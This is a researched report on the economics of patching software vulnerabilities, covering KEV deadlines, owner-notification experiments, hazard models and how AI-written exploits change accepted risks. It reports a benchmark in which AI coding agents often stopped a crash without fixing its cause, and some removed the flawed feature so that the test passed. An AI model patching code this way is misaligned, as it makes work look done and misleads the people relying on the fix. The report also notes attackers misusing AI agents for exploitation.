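Which mixture is right matters a great deal to anyone who has accepted a risk. If 3,500 of the 4,000 critical flaws are unreachable, unexploitable or useless to attackers, only 500 remain, and unlimited labor could only about double the 240 exploited. If just 1,000 are out of play, 3,000 remain, and the number exploited could grow about twelvefold. No published data separates these cases. I think the truth is probably somewhere in between, though the evidence is weak.

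A direct test will soon be possible. If lack of time was the main limit on exploitation, the number of exploited vulnerabilities should grow faster than the number of published ones as agents spread, and low-value products should make up more of the KEV catalog. The August jump in zero-days is only about as large as the growth in disclosures. But it involves flaws that attackers found themselves, so it isn't evidence about the backlog of published ones, which Chauvin's prediction covers.

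### How breaches begin

Another measure is the share of breaches that begin with an exploited vulnerability. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that this share was 31 percent in Verizon's latest yearly study, higher than for any other route. A year earlier it was 20 percent, just behind stolen credentials.

Mandiant's investigations show no such rise. Exploits were the starting point of 33 percent of intrusions in its previous report, according to Pesoli and colleagues, and of 32 percent in 2025, when they were the most common starting point for the sixth year in a row. Verizon pools data from many organizations, while Mandiant sees victims that hire outside investigators. Exploitation may have spread from the kind of victim that hires Mandiant to everyone else, or the mix of organizations supplying data to Verizon may have changed.

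The share of attacks that begin with exploits also depends on how often attackers use other routes. Email phishing fell from 14 percent of Mandiant's cases to 6 percent in a year, while phone calls that trick employees rose to 11 percent. If nothing had replaced the lost phishing cases, the share that began with exploits would have risen even if the number of exploits had not.

Verizon's study year ended in October 2025, before any of the models that wrote working exploits for the Windows kernel, so those models can't have caused the 31 percent. The figure is better treated as a baseline for measuring any effect of AI.

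### The warnings about Metasploit and Shodan

Security professionals have heard before that a new tool would let unskilled people attack everything. Metasploit, a free attack toolkit, has offered ready-made exploits since 2003. Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, has made it easy to find targets since 2009, and in 2018 someone released a program that combined the two. Defenders also adopted both tools to test their own systems. After two decades of free exploits, attackers were known to use 1 percent of vulnerabilities, by VulnCheck's count.

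Critics made a similar point in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used Anthropic's AI to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes one skeptic who accepted that AI "likely lowers labor costs" but denied that it changed the rules, and added that defenders, at least in theory, have better data. Pesoli and colleagues point to the history of fuzzing, the automated search for inputs that crash a program. Fuzzing made some kinds of bugs much cheaper to find, but high-end attacks stayed expensive because turning a crash into a reliable exploit takes much more work.

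The history is a fair reason to distrust predictions that everything unpatched will soon be exploited. Lower labor costs still matter, though, if labor is what kept attackers away from schools and shops. AI also does work that earlier tools left to people. Fuzzing only found crashes, while current models can often turn a crash into an exploit. Metasploit contains only the exploits that somebody has taken the trouble to write, which favors popular products, while the PaperCut attacker's agents wrote what they needed within hours of reading an advisory. The earlier tools are therefore a good guide to AI's effect on widely used software, for which attackers could already get free exploits, but a poor guide to its effect on rarely used programs that nobody had thought worth the effort.

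## Tests of what makes organizations patch faster

The PaperCut attacker built a working attack from scratch in an afternoon, and few organizations can patch that fast. The right remedy depends on the cause of the delay, so each remedy that has been tried also tests a possible cause. If a firm doubles its IT staff and still patches no sooner, a shortage of staff was not what held it back. If a manager receives a deadline and the patch goes in the next day, the firm already had the staff and software it needed and lacked only the incentive.

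Real remedies seldom change only one thing. Moving a website to a cloud company, for instance, both saves labor and shortens outages. Many studies also lack a comparison group to show what the organizations would have done without the remedy.

### Agents that write patches

AI agents that write patches are the newest remedy for a labor shortage. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in 32 open-source C or C++ projects. Each agent received the source code, an input that crashed the program, and the crash report. Most could spend up to $5 per flaw, and none had web access.

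Researchers have often counted a patch as correct if the input that crashed the program no longer does. On average, the agents passed that test on 83.1 percent of the flaws. Shen and colleagues then ran many more inputs, including ones the program should handle normally, and compared the outputs with those of a version they had repaired themselves. By this stricter standard, the agents had fixed only 45.3 percent of the flaws.

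| Agent | Crashes stopped | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |

The crash test also ranks the agents wrongly. GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but fixed slightly fewer flaws. Atlantis, one of the top three systems in a US government contest for automated patching, did worse than the three best general coding agents, even though it could spend $20 per flaw.

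The most common mistake was adding a check where the program crashed without fixing the cause. In one example from an older benchmark, one part of a Ruby interpreter packed a function's arguments wrongly, and another part crashed when unpacking them. The agent added a check to the unpacking code that stopped that crash, but other unpacking routines could still crash, and the program could still silently give wrong answers. Some agents removed the feature that contained the flaw.

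With $25 per flaw instead of $5, the best agent's success rate rose only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent. Sixty-seven of the flaws were not fixed by any of the 11 agents.

The benchmark is harder than everyday patching because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash. They also altered the code so that agents could not repeat a fix from their training data. Stronger models have come out since. But when Shen and colleagues reviewed patches by Codex and Atlantis that had passed every one of the strict checks, about 7 percent still left the cause partly in place.

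### Writing a patch and installing it

Most of the patch gap comes from the time users take to install patches, rather than the time vendors take to write them. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined fixes for more than 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. Developers had written a fix for 79 percent of the vulnerabilities by the day of disclosure. Writing fixes faster would have helped with the other 21 percent, about a quarter of which still had no fix 30 days later. It would have done little for the Australian health agency, where more than half of the delays happened during deployment.

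Agents that write bad patches could even make users slower to patch. About 45 percent of the PatchBench patches that stopped the crash were wrong. If a vendor shipped every patch that passed the crash test, administrators would have a good reason to wait before installing them, at least for flaws as hard as those in PatchBench.

The same technique could help users test patches. An administrator could feed recorded requests to the old and new versions of a program and have an agent investigate every difference in output. Shen and colleagues point out that this comparison is weaker without a version known to be correct, because a good patch changes some outputs on purpose. Still, it might catch many of the faults that administrators now discover from user complaints.

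Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of AI agents that test or install patches inside an organization. An organization could run a simple one by assigning a random half of its servers to the agents and the rest to its staff, then comparing how long each half stayed vulnerable and how often something broke.

The remaining evidence on labor is indirect. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used scans by the security-rating company Bitsight and found that organizations with more employees fixed listed vulnerabilities faster. This fits the labor explanation, since larger organizations can afford specialists. But they may also have better inventories and more pressure from customers and regulators, so the finding is a weak test of labor. PatchBench tests a different workforce, so the labor explanation remains plausible but largely untested.

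### Updates that install themselves

Automatic updates spare administrators from having to notice, schedule and install each patch. Nappa and colleagues found that programs that updated themselves got their patches sooner. Those programs were browsers and document readers on Windows computers, where a bad update inconveniences one person. A bad update to a hospital's records system could do much more harm, and many administrators turn automatic updates off because of such risks. The result therefore shows that automation works where compatibility is a small worry, but it is weak evidence about servers.

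The evidence on cloud hosting has a similar problem. The cloud-hosted sites in the Apache data had fewer fixable flaws, but they had probably also installed the server program more recently, which could explain the difference.

Patches that need no restart target downtime more directly. Microsoft offers "hotpatching" for some versions of Windows. It changes the running code in memory, so a machine restarts for security updates about four times a year instead of every month. In the other months, engineers like those at the Australian health agency would not have to wait for hospitals to approve a restart. Hotpatching would not help with applications, firmware or old versions of Windows, and a hotpatch can still break something.

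The best evidence that restarts affect how quickly organizations patch is still one administrator's account of the German organization that began updating weekly after it moved to Solaris 11.

### What haste costs

Administrators have some reason to fear bad patches. Li and Paxson found 440 vulnerabilities for which developers made further changes more than a day after the first fix. They checked 50 of these by hand and, scaling up the result, estimated that about 7 percent of all security fixes left part of the hole open and nearly 5 percent harmed the software in some other way. Some fixes did both, so about 11 percent had at least one of these problems.

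These rates come from only 50 cases checked by hand, so they could easily be a third too high or too low. They are more likely too low, because Li and Paxson could link a later repair to the original fix only if the developer mentioned it.

Only the harmful fixes are a drawback of patching quickly. An incomplete fix usually leaves the user no worse off, though an administrator who installs it will believe the flaw is gone. Developers took a median of 181.5 days to finish the incomplete fixes.

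Developers repaired the harmful fixes in a median of 33 days, so an administrator who waits that long avoids about half of them, or 2.4 percent of all fixes. If a breach costs twenty times as much as a bad patch, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach during those 33 days is below about 0.12 percent. For the patches that Beattie and colleagues studied around the year 2000, the threshold was 0.45 percent. The two studies counted faults differently, but patches seem to have become reliable enough to justify less waiting.

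Average fault rates don't reflect the rare update that breaks millions of machines at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights. The file was a content update, which told the software what kinds of attack to look for, rather than a vulnerability patch. The crashes were so widespread because CrowdStrike sent the file to all customers at about the same time, including those that had deliberately stayed on an older version of the program. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

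Testing on a few machines first, as Souppaya and Scarfone recommend, would have exposed the fault within minutes. The outage is therefore a good reason to send out automatic updates in stages, but not to leave patches uninstalled for a month.

The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) in November 2026 to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. It was one of a run of outages between November 11 and 17 that also hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, while a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The director's account is one official's explanation for one outage, and patches that go in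 without trouble don't make the news. Still, it fits the trade-off in the economic models, in which organizations should patch sooner and accept more broken systems when the hazard rises.

### A deadline for federal agencies

In November 2021 CISA created the KEV catalog and, in *BOD 22-01*, ordered federal civilian agencies to fix every vulnerability on it by a deadline. CISA replaced this order with the four-question system in June 2026. Most deadlines were three weeks, with a range of one week to six months, according to Edwards. Anyone could use the catalog, but only the agencies had to meet the deadlines, so other organizations provide a comparison.

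*KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, 2023) reports CISA's own results. At federal agencies, the percentage of listed vulnerabilities that stayed open for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent. At state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service, it fell by 31 percent. If the agencies would otherwise have improved as much as the others, the order made their percentage 59 percent lower than it would have been without it.

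The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which may not hold. The agencies may have started from a worse position and so had more easy fixes to make. They were also getting other help with security at the time. The comparison group had signed up for scanning, so it probably cared more about patching than most organizations do. CISA was also evaluating its own program. The Record quoted an even larger improvement from a CISA official's testimony to Congress, a 79 percent fall in the agencies' exposure to listed flaws on internet-facing systems between the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, but that figure has no comparison group.

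Edwards checks CISA's results against data from outside the government, collected by Bitsight. Federal agencies fixed 63 percent more of the listed vulnerabilities by the deadline than other organizations did, an average gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6 percent in time and others fixed 34.2 percent. The data covered only about a fifth of the catalog because Bitsight observes only internet-facing systems, but the difference is in the same direction as in CISA's data.

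In the same data, agencies under a direct order still missed the deadline for nearly half of those one-week critical flaws. Deadlines had little effect on very old flaws at any organization. Across all organizations, owners fixed Heartbleed, a famous flaw from 2014, by its deadline only 0.44 percent of the time. Anyone still running a server with that flaw eight years later had probably forgotten the server or could not replace it.

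Edwards also found that organizations of all kinds fixed half of the listed vulnerabilities within 174 days and half of the unlisted ones within 621. The catalog may not be the cause of the difference, because CISA lists flaws that are already under attack, and these tend to be severe and to get press coverage. Medium-severity flaws took almost equally long to fix whether or not they were listed.

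A deadline might also change only the order in which organizations fix flaws, without increasing how much they can fix. Goldstein and colleagues report that agencies fixed listed vulnerabilities an average of nine days faster than other vulnerabilities, and 36 days faster when the system faced the internet. Part of that gap could come from slower work on unlisted flaws, if the same number of engineers had to fix the listed ones first. CISA has not published how the agencies' patching of unlisted flaws changed. If it slowed, the directive did not increase the agencies' total capacity to patch, though it still directed work to the flaws that attackers were using.

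The agencies could not easily cheat by looking for vulnerabilities less often. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) notes that a dashboard automatically sends their open vulnerabilities to CISA, and that agencies without the connection have to file a report every two weeks. Many private companies set deadlines too, but the people who miss them often write the reports themselves.

Compatibility problems can also keep agencies from meeting deadlines. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) reviewed the orders that came before the KEV catalog. One gave agencies 45 days to update certain devices. According to Smart Cities Dive, only half had done so within six months, and agencies took two years to comply, partly because they had to replace equipment that its makers no longer supported. A deadline can lead an agency to reassign engineers to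 patching, but that doesn't help if the vendor has stopped writing patches for the device.

The federal results are the best evidence that weak incentives were holding back patching for a good share of known vulnerabilities. The agencies sped up much more than similar organizations that had the same list of flaws but no deadline. However, the deadlines were not assigned at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

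### Telling owners about their flaws

Owners can't respond to an incentive to fix a flaw they don't know about. Researchers have run controlled experiments to test what happens when someone tells them. For *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) scanned the internet for three problems: industrial control systems that anyone could reach, machines whose firewalls were laxer on the newer internet protocol, IPv6, and servers that attackers could use to flood other people's networks with traffic. They found about 310,000 machines and randomly assigned the contacts responsible for them to receive different messages. For the industrial systems and the servers, some contacts received no message. For the firewall problem, the team instead compared the results with the rate of fixes before the messages went out.

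The most effective method was a detailed email sent directly to the contact listed for the network. Two weeks later, the share of contacts that had fixed at least one machine was three times as high as in the comparison group for industrial systems, and 2.4 times as high for firewalls. The emails led about an extra 11 percent of contacts to act, and even in the most successful group no more than 18 percent had acted. Li (2019) gives more detail in *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale*. Nearly all of the effect came within days, and a second message a month later had no effect. Some of the emails linked to a web page with instructions, and fewer than 40 percent of the contacts who visited it fixed the problem.

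The emails had no measurable effect on the servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. One explanation is that these servers harm strangers rather than their owners, who therefore had little reason to act. Li suggests instead that earlier campaigns had already reached everyone willing to fix the servers.

All three problems involved settings rather than missing patches, so fixing them required less testing and could break less than ordinary patching. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues studied missing patches in a second experiment, which began in January 2016. They found 43,865 websites running versions of WordPress, a popular website program, that had known flaws. Another 925 sites had flaws in their own code, for which no ready-made update existed. The researchers notified a random four-fifths of the owners through different channels.

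After a month, 26.5 percent of the WordPress sites whose registered owners had received an email were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23.3 percent of the sites whose owners had not. An *Errata Slip* corrects the paper's published gains, but the difference is small either way, about 3 percentage points. Notified owners fixed 12.6 percent of the flaws in their sites' own code, compared with 2.2 percent for the others.

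The contrast makes sense if many WordPress owners were going to update anyway and most of those who never updated ignored the message. Nobody was going to fix the flaws in sites' own code until somebody pointed them out, so the message made much more difference there. Most of the evidence on delay concerns known flaws with published patches. For those flaws, ignorance seems to be a small part of the problem, or at least a part that emails don't solve.

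Most of the emailed reports never reached anyone who could act, and owners or intermediaries opened only 2,064 of the 35,832 (5.8 percent). Among WordPress owners who opened theirs, about 30 percent had fixed the flaw within five days, compared with around 3 percent of sites that would have become safe in that time without a report. People who open such reports are probably more conscientious than other owners, so the tenfold difference exaggerates the effect of a report on an average owner.

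In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues later tested more than 24,000 domains to find out why notifications had so little effect. Reaching the right person remains difficult, and *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding contacts for many affected owners as harder than reporting a flaw to its vendor.

### Making the owner feel the delay

A European internet provider unintentionally tested the effect of changing customers' incentives as well as informing them. It received daily lists of home customers whose devices attackers could use to flood other networks. Once a week it quarantined some of them, which blocked nearly all web browsing and showed them a page explaining the problem. Because the quarantine had limited room, the provider sent others only an email and did nothing about the rest. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues,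 2019) treated the allocation as close to random and followed 1,688 customers.

| Problem | No notice | Email | Email and quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated WordPress, after a month (Stock and colleagues) | 23.3% | 26.5% | Not tested |
| Home devices open to abuse (Çetin and colleagues) | Over 50% | 76% | 87% |

Quarantined customers could at first release themselves without fixing the problem, but 87 percent fixed it anyway. Quarantine, which temporarily cut off their internet access, raised the fix rate by about 11 percentage points compared with email. Some of that gain may have come from the quarantine page being impossible to overlook rather than from the inconvenience.

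Emails worked much better here than in the other experiments, probably because the provider had its customers' real addresses and the customers recognized the sender. The high rate in the group without a notice suggests that many devices had simply gone offline. Of the notified customers who wrote back, 16 percent refused to change how they used their device, which is the closest these experiments come to deliberate risk acceptance. The results come from households, and a provider would hesitate to cut off a hospital.

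Google's warnings about hacked websites put similar pressure on businesses, since visitors who see a warning tend to leave. Li describes 760,935 hijackings between July 2014 and June 2015. Owners cleaned up 43.4 percent of sites that had only a label in search results, but 54.6 percent when browsers also warned visitors and Google emailed the owner. Google didn't assign the warnings at random, so the two groups of sites may have differed in other ways. More than 12 percent of the cleaned sites were attacked again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the attacker's code but left the original weakness.

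### Insurance, ratings and liability

Insurance can make delay more attractive. In the earlier example, with a $500 saving and a $200,000 loss, waiting is worthwhile only if the monthly hazard is below 0.25 percent. If an insurer covers 80 percent of the loss, the organization bears only $40,000, and the threshold rises to 1.25 percent.

Some insurers have written policies to counteract this. Chubb has offered a clause that gives customers 45 days to install a patch for a published vulnerability. If an attacker uses the flaw after that, Chubb pays a share of the claim that shrinks in steps the longer the patch has been available. In the example, cutting the insurer's share from 80 to 40 percent should bring the threshold back down to about 0.4 percent. Publicly available data don't show whether customers with such a clause patch sooner, and the clause can only influence an administrator who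 has heard of it. An insurer could test this by adding the clause to a random half of its renewals and scanning both groups.

Credit ratings might work similarly, by raising borrowing costs for careless companies. In 2019 Moody's lowered its outlook for Equifax, citing the costs of the 2017 breach. The penalty was for the loss, not for the slow patching that led to it. Moody's now publishes analyses of how long companies leave vulnerabilities open, but it has not shown that patching speed affects a company's rating or that companies have started patching faster in response.

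Liability has a longer but discouraging record. In the Apache data, organizations did not consistently patch better after a breach at a competitor or neighbor, even though such breaches can bring lawsuits and bad press. The data end in 2018, a year before Equifax's settlement, so they can't show whether a penalty that large would have had more effect.

Studies disagree about which industries patch fastest. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) reports that health care and telecommunications fix critical vulnerabilities faster than other sectors, and presumes that regulation is the reason. Its median time to fix, 1,668 days, is so much longer than in other studies that it may measure something different. In the Apache data, health care also did slightly better than average, but finance, which regulators also watch closely, did slightly worse. These differences are too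 small and inconsistent to separate the effect of regulation from that of the software each industry runs.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is too new to have measurable effects on patching. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that the act will struggle because it judges a product's safety at one point in time, while attackers now exploit many flaws within days of disclosure. The paper's data cover 1,632 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, nearly all from CISA's catalog, so they show how quickly attackers exploit such flaws, but not how likely a given flaw is to be exploited.

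Most of the act's duties fall on manufacturers, who don't install patches for their customers. But one provision requires products to install security updates automatically by default, where appropriate, and to let users opt out. If many buyers of industrial equipment opt out, their reasons would help to show whether buyers had previously left machines unpatched through inattention or for fear that an update would break them.

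## How to re-evaluate an exposure that was accepted when attacks cost more

A manager who signed a risk acceptance in 2024 assumed, often without writing it down, that nobody would go to much trouble to break into that system. Even if the flaw and the server are the same today, reviewing the decision means working out which parts of that assumption have changed, and by how much.

### Three parts of the hazard

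The hazard is the product of three chances:

hazard = chance that a working exploit exists × chance per month that attackers try it on this kind of target × chance that an attempt gets through

AI has raised the chance that an attacker has a working exploit more than it has raised the other chances, because a model can now write an exploit for $1,000 to $2,000. That chance was already 100 percent for a flaw with a free exploit in Metasploit, so AI doesn't raise it.

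The second chance, that someone attacks the system, has risen too, because attacks on small targets pay when each attack costs less, and because one attacker with agents can handle many more targets. The third, that an attempt gets through, has changed least. An attempt still needs a network path to the system with nothing blocking the attack, and a cheaper exploit doesn't create a path. Cheaper exploits do matter once an attacker has got into the network some other way, such as with a stolen password, and can then afford an exploit for each machine inside.

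The numbers in this table are invented, but they show why the change depends on the starting point.

| System | Exploit exists | Attackers try it, per month | Attempt gets through | Hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular product, 2024 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Popular product, now | 100% | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Old company server, 2024 | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Old company server, now | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
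| Rare program at a small firm, 2024 | 2% | 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Rare program at a small firm, now | 30% | 2% | 50% | 0.3% |

The rare program's hazard rises thirtyfold, compared with 1.5 times for the popular product, because almost all of the rare program's earlier safety came from attackers' lack of interest. The rare program is still the safer of the two, but accepting its flaw may have been sensible in 2024 and a mistake now. The popular product was already a bad risk to accept in 2024.

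The evidence that small organizations see the largest change is thin. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modeled nine kinds of attack with and without AI. In the ransomware models, AI brought in more attackers and led to many more successful attacks against small companies, but made little difference to large ones. In the models of attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large targets, but successful attacks still grew more for small ones. Most of the estimates came from a language model simulating security experts, and all of them predate the AI models that can write Windows exploits. There seem to be no estimates for rarely used software, so the argument there rests on the economics.

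### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a company runs the old server in the table and will retire it in 24 months. The vendor no longer writes patches for it. The company could rent a supported replacement for $5,000 a month, after paying $30,000 to move its data. A compromise would cost the company $2 million.

Each month of waiting saves $5,000 in rent. Under the waiting rule, the threshold hazard is $5,000 ÷ $2 million, or 0.25 percent a month. At the old hazard of 0.1 percent, a month's expected loss is $2,000, so waiting saves money. At 0.5 percent, the expected loss is $10,000, twice what waiting saves.

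Over the whole 24 months, counting at most one compromise,

expected loss = $2 million × (1 − (1 − hazard)²⁴)

This gives about $47,000 at the old hazard and $227,000 at the new one. The replacement costs $150,000 over the same period, so it was not worth buying in 2024 but is now. It breaks even at a hazard of about 0.32 percent, slightly above the monthly threshold, because the company also has to recover the cost of moving its data.

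The company could also add a compensating control, such as putting the server on a separate network. If the control removes 80 percent of the hazard, the hazard falls back to 0.1 percent and the expected loss to $47,000. Running the control for $1,500 a month adds $36,000, for a total of $83,000, which is less than the total for either the replacement or doing nothing.

But the 80 percent is a guess, and there seems to be no published figure for how much hazard a typical control removes. If this one removed only half, the expected loss would be $117,000 and the total $153,000, slightly more than the cost of replacement. Separating the server from the network is likely to help more than filtering out one known exploit, because it reduces the third chance, which AI has changed least.

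### How much the answer moves

Nobody has measured how much AI has multiplied the hazard of an unpatched flaw. For a critical flaw that attackers haven't used yet, a multiplier of 2 to 12 is defensible. This range comes from comparing 2025's critical flaws with the few that CISA listed as exploited, and it depends on how many of the unlisted flaws attackers could exploit with unlimited labor.

Attackers don't have unlimited labor yet, so even 2 may be too high for now. The range may also be too low, because it counts flaws rather than victims, and agents let attackers hit more organizations with each flaw. Murray and colleagues found large disagreements when nine human experts estimated one of the scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. In places, the human experts predicted an increase in risk more than ten times what the simulated experts predicted. Murray and colleagues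 advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

The old hazard is uncertain too. The table shows the company's expected loss over 24 months for three starting points.

| Old hazard per month | No change | Twice as high | Five times | Twelve times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | $14,000 | $29,000 | $71,000 | $166,000 |
| 0.1% | $47,000 | $94,000 | $227,000 | $503,000 |
| 0.3% | $139,000 | $269,000 | $608,000 | $1,170,000 |

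The replacement is worth buying wherever the expected loss in the table is above $150,000. That requires a multiplier near the top of the range if the old hazard is the lowest in the table, and one above about 3.2 in the middle row, while any multiplier in the range is enough at the highest old hazard. The cost of a compromise matters just as much as the multiplier. If a compromise would cost $1 million, every expected loss in the table halves, and a fivefold increase in the hazard no longer justifies the replacement in the middle row.

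AI may also reduce the saving from waiting. Pesoli and colleagues suggest that AI may help defenders most by shortening repairs, for example by drafting patches and building test cases. If a supported replacement cost $3,000 a month to run instead of $5,000, the threshold hazard would fall to 0.15 percent, and some exposures accepted earlier would no longer be worth leaving in place, even if attackers had not changed.

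Two years without an incident, which the manager may point to, are only weak evidence for the lower hazard. The chance of two such years is about 98 percent at a monthly hazard of 0.1 percent and about 89 percent at 0.5 percent.

### A rule that needs no hazard estimate

Few organizations can estimate their hazard, and federal agencies no longer need to. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on June 10, 2026, sets deadlines based on the answers to four yes-or-no questions. The full table below is from CERT/CC.

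| In KEV | Attack automatable | Control gained | Reachable from the internet | Not reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
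| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

The answers are rough stand-ins for the parts of the hazard. A KEV listing means that somebody is using an exploit. Automation makes it worth trying an exploit on many small targets. Internet exposure indicates whether attackers can get through. The amount of control an attacker gains is a crude measure of loss because it ignores what the machine is for, so a test server and a payroll server with the same flaw get the same deadline.

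CISA defers low-risk flaws to free staff for the dangerous ones. The deadlines also change when the facts about a flaw change, and a KEV listing shortens most of them.

"Next upgrade" means the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. That may be a few months away for a modern server, but if nobody plans to rebuild a legacy system, deferring a fix until its next upgrade amounts to accepting the risk indefinitely.

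Agencies need all four answers for every flaw. In *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA promises to publish three of them for every CVE and leaves agencies to work out which of their systems are exposed. VulnCheck, which sells such assessments, says the published answers cover only 45.8 percent of CVEs. An agency that has to guess the rest may be tempted to answer "no" to the automation question, because "no" usually brings a later deadline.

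FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for US government use, closes that loophole. Its rules require cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. Applying that assumption to CISA's table would remove both "next upgrade" entries and give every flaw a deadline of at most 60 days, including the 60 percent that one large agency could otherwise have deferred. Agents that find targets and write exploits let attackers automate attacks on more flaws each month, so the relief CISA offers may shrink even if it never changes the directive.

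The directive's deadlines and FedRAMP's rules take effect on December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its rules mandatory in June 2027 but moved the date up because of the directive. Cloud companies that miss the December deadline can keep their certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. Companies may also use compensating controls that make a flaw harder to exploit automatically or to reach, instead of removing it completely.

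Under the rule, agencies score each flaw separately, but attackers combine them, and no choice of deadlines can fix that. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* describes a flaw in an internet-facing IBM web server and another in Windows' internal login system. Neither is urgent by itself, but an attacker could use the first to get into the network and the second to take it over.

### Is a KEV listing too late?

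Many organizations outside government accept a flaw until CISA lists it. How long they wait depends on the flaw's age. *The KEV gap* (2026), by the security company Barracuda, reports a median of nine days between publication and listing for vulnerabilities published since 2022. *ThreatLens* (2026), a system for ranking vulnerabilities, reports a median of 639 days. Barracuda attributes the multi-year gaps mostly to attackers returning to old flaws, the kind that risk acceptances tend to cover.

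ComplianceHub (2026) describes two such cases from August 2026. A 2015 flaw in libuser, a Linux component that manages user accounts, got a two-week deadline, and a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server got three days. An agency that had accepted the SQL Server flaw years earlier would have had less time to fix it than many organizations need to approve a restart.

The listing date is also a poor guide to when attacks began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected dates for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. For about two-thirds, the earliest date they could find was the day a catalog listed the flaw. Only 875 had a first-hand observation, such as an attack on a decoy server. Among the 366 vulnerabilities for which they could tell whether the fix or the evidence of exploitation came first, the fix came first in 307, by a median of 188 days.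 Attacks may have started well before a catalog listed the flaw, so organizations may have had less time to patch than that median suggests.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 show the delay on a scale of days. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported a deadline of October 29, eight days after the fixes came out and 12 days after Amazon's decoys recorded the first attempt. The new table would shorten the delay if CISA judged such flaws automatable and capable of giving total control, because internet-facing systems would then have three days even without a listing.

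Some systems warn of attacks before CISA lists a vulnerability, but the lead time varies. *TIBlender* (2026), which searches social media for signs of attacks, detected eight exploited vulnerabilities before CISA listed them, one by 13.4 days but five by less than two days. *ThreatLens* predicts further ahead. In its test, its weekly top 20 included 80 percent of the vulnerabilities that CISA later listed, more than three times EPSS's share. The test had a far higher proportion of future KEV entries than the CVE register does, so the ranking would probably be less accurate in everyday use.

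A low EPSS score is a weak reason to keep accepting an exposure. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that 42 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a day had EPSS scores below 10 percent. EPSS is still useful, because attackers never exploit most low-scoring flaws, but some of the fastest attacks will hit flaws it had rated as unlikely to be exploited.

An organization that waits for CISA to list a flaw before patching it is assuming that attackers will hit others first. That was reasonable when campaigns took weeks to spread. The PaperCut attacker went from the first victim to hundreds in two days, so by the time CISA lists a flaw like that, many of the organizations that waited may already be victims.

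### What a simulated network shows about priorities

In *VulnGym*, Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of patching matters more than its speed. They simulated a company network of 100 machines for a year, with real vulnerabilities from 2020 appearing on their publication dates. The defender scanned every week and then patched one vulnerability at a time. The attacker learned which machines to attack, and how, by trial and error over 1,000 practice runs against an undefended network.

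The defender followed one of three rules: patch the most severe flaws first, patch the most important machines first, or patch the machines most central to the network first. At high effort, the defender patched about three times as fast as at low effort. The researchers ran each combination 100 times. In the main scenario, the attacker won by stealing or destroying data on at least three database machines.

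| Patched first | Effort | Average days to patch | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important machines | Low | 13 | 56% |
| Important machines | High | 4 | 3% |
| Severe flaws | Low | 10 | 100% |
| Severe flaws | High | 4 | 83% |
| Central machines | Low | 10 | 100% |
| Central machines | High | 4 | 92% |

A team that started with the important machines stopped more attacks than a team that started with the severe flaws, even though the first team took more than three times as long per patch on average. Judging the two teams by their median time to patch would favor the team that stopped fewer attacks.

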